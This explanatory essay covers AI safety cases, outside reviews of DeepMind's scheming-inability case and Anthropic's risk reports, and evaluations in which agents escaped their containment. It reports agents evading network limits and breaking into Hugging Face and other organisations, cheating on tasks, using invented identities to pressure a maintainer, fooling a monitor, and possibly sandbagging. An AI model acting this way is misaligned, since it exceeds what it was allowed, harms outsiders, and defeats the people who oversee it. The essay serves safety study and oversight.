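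The people writing a safety case should stop only when their conclusion is "indefeasible", meaning that they cannot conceive of any new information that would change their judgement. For a claim about how a language model will behave, this looks close to impossible, because anyone who has read about evaluation awareness can readily conceive of such information. The people in charge may accept an unrefuted doubt as a residual risk under this method, but how far the case can be trusted then depends heavily on who they are and how many doubts they accept.

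The standard is easier to meet when a claim concerns the design. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. An engineer could calculate that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the fuel into a dangerous arrangement, but it is much more convincing to point out that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material. Similarly, the hospital could argue that its agent is unlikely to misuse an administrator's password, or it could make sure that the agent can't access one.

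### Guarding the model

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from this that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in AI systems that could do grave harm. Engineers gain confidence in critical software largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, and nobody understands a trained model that well. Evaluators therefore have to treat the model as a black box and rely on random tests, red-teaming and robustness checks, which Bloomfield and Rushby say "deliver very low confidence". More testing won't raise confidence enough, because tests alone cannot establish failure rates as low as critical systems require.

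Their alternative is to rely on the model as little as possible. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) develops this idea at greater length. Engineers surround the model with simpler components, called guards, that they can understand fully. This works best when producing an answer is hard but checking it is easy. For example, operators can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits by measuring a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without modelling everything that happens in the core. Engineers can build a guard without knowing how the model produces its outputs. At the hospital, the database rule in Requirement 3 and the comparison program in Requirement 4 are both guards.

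None of the company or national AI safety frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby had examined by late 2024 mentioned guards of this kind. Developers mostly responded to a problem by adjusting the model itself, which the two compare to leaving a fox in charge of the henhouse. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention has moved from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when it should have gone the other way.

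Bloomfield and Rushby, who support this argument, also give one of the best replies to it, which is that many guards have to perceive the world. A guard that stops a driverless car from hitting a cyclist must recognise the cyclist, and the only good way to do this uses machine learning. They therefore accept that engineers will sometimes need assurance of the AI components too, and describe a range of designs that depend on those components to different degrees.

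A model that gives advice is even harder to guard, because no short list of measurements can separate a helpful answer about viruses from a dangerous one. The available guards are classifiers and monitors. These are usually trained models too, so people can test them only in the ways that Bloomfield and Rushby find inadequate. One of Anthropic's monitors accepted Claude Mythos 5's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. Adding a second, different model as a check probably makes a system safer, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it is hard to say how much safer, because the two models may fail together.

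Guards bring hazards of their own. If Requirement 4's program raises a false alarm and pauses the agent during an urgent repair, the delay could itself cause harm.

The phrase "very low confidence" is also too sweeping for modest claims. Three hundred independent runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, which is enough for many everyday uses. The argument is strongest where a single failure would be a disaster. People might also come to understand models better. Buhl and colleagues expect that safety cases will increasingly need to draw on knowledge of what happens inside a model, though they describe the research as nascent. Other researchers propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which a verifier would check the system's behaviour against a formal specification and a model of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this proposal but say it covers only three of the eight steps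 of critical engineering. It leaves out hazard analysis and the check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard.

They have good reason to insist on those steps. By their account, accidents of modern aircraft have come from requirements that were wrong or missing, and none has come from a failure to verify that the software met its requirements. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the engineers had not dealt with what would happen if a single sensor failed.

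### Where the argument starts

An engineer has to know what a system is for to build a safeguard for it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, applies the same principle to machine learning. It begins with the hazards of a whole system and the safety requirements that engineers have derived from them. The engineers work out what the learned component must do to help meet those requirements. They then set requirements for the training data, train the model, verify it and integrate it into the system, writing the matching part of the safety case at each stage.

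If the hospital were training its own program to recognise duplicate bookings, it could use AMLAS to start from the hazard "the live software omits an ordered appointment" and derive a limit on how often the program may mistake a weekly appointment for a duplicate. From that limit, it would derive a requirement that the training data include plenty of weekly patients. Somebody could then trace the reason for every test back to a possible harm to a patient.

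Goemans and colleagues start instead with a capability that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. They say a real safety case should specify the deployment, but their template would be much the same for a model that books appointments as for one that writes advertisements.

The hospital can't use much of AMLAS on its agent, because the supplier chose the training data and won't retrain the model for one customer. The supplier can't start from the hospital's hazards, because it doesn't know them and has many thousands of other customers. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore assign the hazard analysis to whoever builds the application, and ask which general claims about a model would be most useful to them. A hospital would probably learn more from "this model searches for credentials in one task in 2,000" than from "this model is below our threshold".

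York's more recent BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded"), which Habli and colleagues published in 2025, is a pattern for a whole-system safety case that is meant to cover both narrow components and general-purpose models. It treats the hazardous behaviour of advanced models as one part of the case for a system in its setting. This approach suits the hospital's problem, but it still depends on the supplier to provide model evidence that the hospital could not produce.

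Ibrahim Habli also co-wrote the March 2026 critique by Feakins and colleagues, who think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without most of the method. They argue that researchers justify safety cases for AI by citing the record of safety cases in other industries, and that this record can't support their work unless they also adopt the method behind it, in which engineers manage risk from the first design to the system's retirement.

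Feakins and colleagues also doubt that AI researchers have settled what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who would decide.

Their remedy is to build the safety case on an ordinary risk assessment. Developers would first try to eliminate each hazard. Where they couldn't, they would make it less likely or less severe, log what they did, and have a named person accept the remaining risk. In their example, a model can provide information about dangerous weapons because its training data covered them, and the data are too vast to clean completely. The developer trains the model to refuse, finds that people can still bypass the refusals, and adds training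 in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. The named person then decides whether to accept the side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more.

The critics also draw a GSN tree for two dangers, weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment (when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims). Under each, the developer must show what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards. This would expose a developer who had done nothing until the final tests. But the evidence at the bottom of the tree comes from the same AI research that the critics consider inadequate, and organising it better doesn't make it stronger. Their top goal, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", is also no more specific to a particular setting than the claims they criticise.

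### Paper safety

Some critics think safety cases are flawed in any industry. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find that it is. Buhl and colleagues list Leveson among several authors who have warned that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and review. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that people produce and file because the rules require it.

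The standard example of a safety case that failed is the one for the Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), the inquiry that Leveson cites, found that the people who prepared the case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and so missed the danger the case should have revealed.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That describes the ideal fairly, but the Nimrod's engineers were also supposed to follow it and did not.

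Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, and that such evidence is hard to produce, so data can't settle the dispute. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but they also write them and so may be biased. The alternatives also have drawbacks. A regulator can easily check whether a developer has followed a fixed rule, but nobody yet knows which rules would make an advanced model safe, and a good rule may be out of date within months.

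The usual answer to confirmation bias is independent challenge. Buhl and colleagues want developers to assign the writing, reviewing and stress-testing of a case to different parts of the company, and to involve outsiders. Reviewers should rerun some of the evaluations. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to look for contrary evidence and argue the opposing case.

A safety case needs more than a formally independent reviewer. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had approved the work without checking it properly. A reviewer of an AI safety case faces further obstacles because the developer knows far more about the model, may keep much of the case confidential, and usually has a release date in mind. Review is useful only if the reviewer has the time, skill and access to find a fault, and if finding one can delay the release.

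The hospital in the example could do this on a small scale. It could ask a clinic receptionist and an engineer who had no part in setting up the agent to spend a week on the claim that the agent will cause a patient to miss treatment within a year. The receptionist would probably ask about the reminder letters early in the week.

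## What outside reviewers found in published safety cases

Six outside reviewers spent three months examining a safety case that Google DeepMind published in May 2025. The case, made by Phuong and colleagues in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's models, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers don't share. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised the case as unusually explicit but found gaps that would matter a great deal if anyone relied on it to deploy the model.

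Each reviewer worked about one day a week, for a total of four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped devise, and relied almost entirely on public documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft.

### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind's top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. As Barrett and colleagues set it out, the claim depends on two premises:

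1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both "top human-level" stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight. Situational awareness is its ability to work out and use details of the setting it is running in. If a model needs both to cause the harm, lacking either one prevents it, so DeepMind had to establish only half of the second premise by showing that the model lacks one of these abilities.

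DeepMind based its claim that a model needs so much stealth on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people. This argument holds only if people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, if DeepMind watches its models at least as closely as its staff, and if models resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. To support its claim that a model needs situational awareness, DeepMind appealed to expert consensus and cited two papers.

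The second premise depends on 16 tests, five of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of each. In the stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent that can close more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In the situational awareness test, a setting stops the model from writing answers long enough for its task, and the model can succeed only by noticing and changing the setting. Other stealth tests require a model to hide the traces of its actions, phrase forbidden content so that a filter misses it, or covertly sway a person's decision.

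Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly at hiding its traces and evading the filter, and did not reliably solve the awareness tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that this later model solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, and calls this an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind left out the fifth stealth test because earlier models had already solved it. In November 2025, DeepMind published the same totals for Gemini 3 Pro.

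### Did anyone rely on it?

The reviewers, Barrett and colleagues, could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or meant it as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the case, but the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the company's capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The reviewers applied the standards of a deployment decision, so some of their criticisms would be harsh if Phuong and colleagues meant only to show how such an argument might go.

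By November 2025, though, Google DeepMind was using the inability argument in practice. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company replied that severe real-world harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. Its use of the argument to discount a worrying behaviour test makes the reviewers' choice of standard easier to defend.

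### What the reviewers had to supply themselves

DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" in the safety case. Elsewhere it had referred to incidents that significantly harm humanity and said that society should decide where the threshold lies. It is reasonable to give society the final say, but a reviewer needs some threshold to judge whether a model could cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues therefore set their own at a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

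The reviewers also had to work out which system the claim was about. The case refers to an "AI model" in "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few DeepMind researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain products such as Android and Chrome. The reviewers sketched a plausible deployment with eleven components, including memory, tools, permissions, monitors and the people who approve actions. By their account, DeepMind had tested only the language model itself. This is slightly unfair, because the awareness tests did run the model as an agent on a Linux computer. But most of those tests lasted a single session, so a model that could learn about its surroundings gradually, through memory or repeated use, could still have failed them all.

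DeepMind's safety case included a limited risk assessment describing three threats, in which a model sabotages code, research or people's decisions. The reviewers considered this a useful start, but found no hazard log with causes and severities, no target for how much to reduce risk, and nothing linking each test to a safety requirement. They said such documents might exist inside the company.

The reviewers also searched for routes to harm themselves and found several that the safety case did not cover. A model might help write the software that monitors other models and leave small blind spots, which a more capable successor could exploit months later. Engineers who rely on AI for more and more of their work might stop understanding their own systems, and then nobody would notice a fault, even if the model were perfectly aligned. A researcher might also mistakenly set up a test with real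 credentials and an open internet connection. In that scenario, the model would need skill at hacking and planning, while stealth and situational awareness would help but not be required. Anthropic's models later broke into real systems during exercises with a similar misconfiguration.

### Harm in plain sight

The reviewers most directly challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and offered two counterexamples. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for the premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees.

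On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. People at both companies could do enormous damage with a single change, and the ordinary controls failed without anyone needing to hide anything.

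Knight Capital lost less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike meets it. DeepMind would gain little by objecting that both incidents were accidents, whereas its argument concerns deliberate sabotage. An engineer who approves an update looks at the update, not its author's motives, so a harmful change that gets through by accident could also get through on purpose. A saboteur who needs only one such change has little to conceal beforehand.

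DeepMind's best reply would be that its controls are better than CrowdStrike's were. That may well be true, but the safety case doesn't describe them. The illustrative hospital agent is a smaller but even simpler counterexample. It openly deletes the weekly patients' appointments at a clerk's request and reports that the job is done.

The evidence that a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm was also weaker than "expert consensus" suggests. Ngo and colleagues argue in one of the two cited papers that awareness enables a model to deceive its developers, but they also discuss alignment failures that don't require it. If either ability alone could be enough for severe harm, showing that a model lacks one doesn't rule that harm out. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both.

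### Moderate support and weak support

To weigh the tests, two of the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They graded the support for three claims about each ability:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
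| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The same test results can support a claim about a model more strongly than a claim about the deployed system. In an invented example, a model without some ability fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 30% of the time. Someone who started with even odds and saw a model fail should now be 76% confident that it lacks the ability. But the tests leave out the tools, memory and instructions around a deployed model, which could also supply the ability. If a deployed system with the ability would still fail these tests 80% of the time, the same failure would raise confidence that the system lacks it from 50% to only 54%. Barrett and colleagues gave no figures of their own, because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped too much to count separately.

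In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model has to realise that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. Another test concerns a broken tool and the last concerns information in logs, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model that understands its situation could also fail because it gives up too easily or handles tools badly.

The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests, hiding traces and evading a filter, did much to support DeepMind's claim. The rule-breaking test was less informative because a model might do badly at it through poor planning. The other two were, if anything, weak evidence against the claim. In the test of covert influence, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection, though this may reflect persuasiveness more than stealth.

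The test of hiding traces, one of the two tests that mattered most, was also quickly losing its value and had little margin left. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors over the next four months. Google DeepMind reported that within three months, Deep Think had approached human performance on this test and matched it on rule-breaking. DeepMind still judged that Deep Think fell short across the whole set, and the human scores came from very few people.

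The two reviewers who did this grading found it a useful discipline but said the grades themselves were not directly useful. The grades are best read as a careful opinion about where the argument is weak.

### Three arguments against the case

Barrett and colleagues also wrote three counter-cases to show that DeepMind hadn't justified its conclusion. They did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause a disaster.

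The reviewers' first objection is to using tests to show that a model lacks an ability. A model aware enough to deliberately underperform on an awareness test would get the same score as a model with no awareness. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, known as sandbagging, but the reviewers found no measure in the safety case to rule it out. They also object that the case relies almost entirely on one kind of evidence, the model's behavior in particular tasks, to support a claim about what it could do in any task.

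The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind did not say who reviews a model's work, how fast they respond or who can shut the model down. Staff may be unable to read everything a model produces, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. Reviewers get tired and come to trust the model. If models help write the monitoring software, the oversight isn't independent of them.

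This is a serious problem for what DeepMind presents as an inability argument. Its threshold for dangerous stealth depends on how good the oversight is, so the case is partly a control argument, which requires tests of the safeguards. The reviewers noticed this confusion on first reading but did not develop the point.

The third counter-case is that testing a model can't show how the company around it will behave. Test results don't carry over to an updated version unless somebody controls the changes. The testing software might have faults, or a model with access to its code might tamper with it. Somebody also needs the authority to delay a release despite commercial pressure. Aviation and nuclear regulators examine an organisation as well as its product for reasons like these.

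DeepMind had already named ten of the 20 defeaters that the review lists, including sandbagging, noisy human scores and the chance that economic pressure would weaken oversight. Few developers publish so many objections to their own argument. However, DeepMind did not estimate the risk that these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

With more time, the reviewers would also have pursued their doubt that the case deals with what a model can do but ignores what it tends to do. Later tests supply some of the missing evidence. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the AI model running the test acted as a red team. These rates would hardly matter for severe harm if the inability argument were sound, but they matter more if a model can do serious damage without stealth.

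### Reviewing from the inside

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with far better access. Like safety cases, these reports argue for a conclusion about the danger from the company's own models, but they don't use the formal notation. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose, and published an internal review and METR's review alongside it.

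Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other materials, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed with the report's assessment of the risk. As an outside reviewer that had seen the passages omitted from the public version, METR could tell readers whether they mattered.

METR's March 2026 review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report had two rounds. METR first assessed the unredacted version of 11 February, then a revised version it received on 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, and said it would write another if the public version changed in a way that affected its opinion. METR thought the evidence was clearly presented on the whole, but that more analysis would help in some places. In May, METR (2026) followed the same procedure for the section on automated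 research in Anthropic's February risk report.

METR's main doubt about the Opus 4.6 report was whether Anthropic's tests would reveal a dangerous model. Barrett and colleagues had the same doubt about DeepMind's tests. Yet METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, while Barrett and colleagues did not accept DeepMind's. One reason is that they were answering different questions. METR gave its own opinion of the risk and could draw on evidence from outside the report, such as the weeks of public use without a major incident. Barrett and colleagues asked whether DeepMind's argument established its conclusion, which it could fail to do even if the conclusion was true.

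The other reason is the reviewers' access to developers. Barrett and colleagues spent much of their time reconstructing missing documents. They say that in a closer exchange with the developer, they might have rejected the case early and asked for those documents. METR could question Anthropic, but it depended on the company's willingness to share information.

Both kinds of review are slow. If a review took three months and the case was meant to last four, the developer would have one month to use the result. The DeepMind review came out in April 2026, almost a year after the case it examined and five months after DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro.

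### Who must now submit to review

American states have begun to require some outside checking, and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, goes furthest. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they deploy a new or substantially changed model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the report must summarise the assessments' results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from internal use, which is the kind of deployment DeepMind's case was about.

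Illinois requires a summary of a company's risk analysis and its results, but not a structured argument connecting them. From January 2028, it will also require a yearly independent audit. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own standards, and that New York dropped a similar audit requirement from its law after heavy industry lobbying. The maximum penalty under the Illinois law is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

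California's SB 53 requires much the same framework and reports as Illinois does, but it doesn't require an audit. The law firm Akerman says neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their published plans.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to requiring a safety case. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that sign its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report must contain test results, a risk analysis and a justification of why the risk is acceptable, including the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

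The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are arrangements for supervising a company, and none requires it to produce test results, a risk analysis or an argument.

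A compliance audit could miss the main weakness Barrett and colleagues found. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Under the framework, a model is acceptable if it reaches none of the company's capability levels, on the grounds that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. An Illinois auditor could confirm that DeepMind had run its tests and applied this rule correctly without asking whether a model needs stealth to cause harm.

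## When the evaluation is itself a hazardous activity

In an April 2026 review, Barrett and colleagues described how a mistakenly open internet connection could make a test dangerous. That same month, Anthropic's models began breaking into real organisations' systems during tests with a similar mistake, and the company did not find out until July.

Testers switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. They then direct a capable agent, with fewer protections than any customer's version has, to attack computers. If the agent can reach a real computer, the test itself can cause a loss.

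### Three tests that reached real targets

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in attacking software. The agents were supposed to work without internet access and mostly without contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their tasks. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

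The tasks themselves contributed to the incident. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no known solution. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, its models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told they had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, had left one open. In four runs, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published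 malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic later examined these three incidents and a fourth for signs of what its models believed.

AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 runs in all, to compare the networks. It deliberately left the internet connected so that the agents would have what a human attacker would have, and it turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

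Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. But nine of those ten involved Claude Mythos 5, which accounted for only 43 of the runs, so its rate was about 21%. Neither figure is a dependable failure rate, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts and files that earlier agents had left on the internet.

OpenAI's agents also shared their discoveries, and most had already obtained the expected answer by cheating. Poor containment therefore makes a test both less safe and weaker as evidence. An evaluator who counts a hundred separate attempts may have only a few independent ones, with the other agents copying from them.

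### How engineers run dangerous tests

In older industries, engineers treat a dangerous test as an operation with its own hazards, which they analyse separately from those of the finished product. The American military standard MIL-STD-882E prohibits exposing people, equipment or the environment to a known risk, in tests or in normal service, until the proper authority has accepted that risk.

A hazard analysis of a test covers what the test could damage, which usual protections it removes, and what will replace them. In the hospital example, the practice copy of the appointment software might still be connected to the service that sends patients their reminders. Testing the instruction "remove old duplicate bookings" could then send real patients messages saying that their treatment has been cancelled. The hazard is that the test changes a live appointment or contacts a real patient. One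 requirement would be that testers try to reach the live server and the reminder service from the agent's machine before each session, and start only if both attempts fail.

The testers also need to write down stop criteria in advance, meaning the conditions under which somebody must end the test. Rocket ranges have a strict version of this. Before a launch, range safety staff draw limits around the planned path, and a safety officer destroys the rocket if it crosses them. The officer works for the range, so the team that wants the flight to succeed doesn't make the decision. On some newer rockets an onboard computer makes it, because a person may be too slow.

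The test at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 is the standard warning about neglecting all this. It was meant to improve safety by finding out whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam supply could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The planners thought of it as an electrical test, so the people responsible for the reactor's safety had little part in it. Staff disconnected the emergency cooling system beforehand. The grid then needed the plant's power for about nine more hours, so the night shift ran the test.

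The plan called for the reactor to run at 700 megawatts of heat or more. Its power fell far below that, and the operators could raise it only to about 200, but they ran the test anyway. They had also blocked an automatic shutdown that the test would have triggered, so that they could repeat the test if it failed. The reactor exploded less than a minute after the test began. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months.

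INSAG-7, a 1992 report on the Chernobyl accident by an international group of nuclear safety advisers, put much more of the blame on the reactor's design than earlier accounts had. Nobody enforced the planned power level for the test, and when the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods made things worse by at first increasing the power in part of the core. The mechanism for stopping a test therefore needs testing too, preferably before anyone relies on it.

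### Which protections the AI tests had

None of the AI tests did harm on anything like that scale, but they lacked several of the same protections:

| Protection | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier between the agent and real targets | Tested beforehand, but agents found unknown flaws in it | Assumed to exist; nobody had checked every connection | Internet left open on purpose |
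| Monitoring during the runs | In use elsewhere in the company, but not on these tests | No real-time monitoring | General security monitoring only |
| Time from the first known intrusion or attempt against an outsider to a halt | Ten days | About three months | Three days |

None of the three announcements describes a separate hazard analysis of the test. AISI came closest, because it had weighed the risk of internet access for earlier models and judged it acceptable. It says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where a model could look for the answer.

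AISI had a working way to stop its tests. Once its security team received an alert on 28 July, staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the tests when the first warnings came. In late May, one team had seen agents reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity brought down a shared internal service, and security staff repaired it, closed one weakness and let the evaluations resume. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the earlier observations were, and they treated the incident as a damaged service, much as Chernobyl's planners had treated their test as an electrical one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's own technical account, that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

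OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This probably slightly overstates how well the monitors it had in July would have done, because the company has since used the incident to improve how it detects this kind of behaviour. But even a less sensitive monitor would have been better than none.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards during development only for Critical models. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had not declared any model Critical at the time, so the framework did not require safeguards for the test.

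Reading some of the transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute for checking the connection first. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six.

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its later experiments weakened that account, because Mythos 5 kept attacking despite fairly clear evidence that the target was real. The distinction matters less than it seems for test design, since a barrier has to hold whether the model is mistaken or misaligned. AISI likewise says that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries.

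In AISI's worst case, a volunteer maintainer's caution prevented harm. The maintainer had never agreed to take part in the test and didn't know it was happening. A range officer clears people out of the danger area before a launch, but evaluators can't remove bystanders from the internet.

### Stopping sooner

Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It now says that test environments, including those that outside companies build, need the same security standard as any other system its models run in. It plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and to check those companies more strictly. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved within the rules, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

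*OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspended many of its research workloads and assessed each one before letting it restart. OpenAI applied the strictest safeguards to Astra and all other cyber work, and gave safety research priority in the move to new environments. It now monitors every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

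The new monitoring includes a stop criterion. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the delay could reach an hour. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the break-in took days. It might have been too slow for Anthropic's malicious software, which was public for about an hour and ran on 15 systems in that time. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown, and rocket ranges have been moving toward automatic shutdown as well.

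The August measures did not prevent another escape. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November safety statement, a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September through a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. By November, it had also built a central control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control works from the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.

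### A safety case before training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

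Buhl and colleagues had already proposed in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and they counted training as development. The July incidents gave a concrete reason for the proposal, since agents in OpenAI's training runs had been reaching the internet weeks before the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's guidelines. Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit their test environments, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. They should also track how often models recognise a test, and set levels at which the run must stop. A live monitor should alert someone on call and automatically pause the affected run before it does harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment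 inside or outside the company.

These practices are sensible, but they become a safety case only when someone argues that they make a particular run safe enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted whether the proposals would be sufficient but thought that fully carrying them out would put developers far ahead of current practice.

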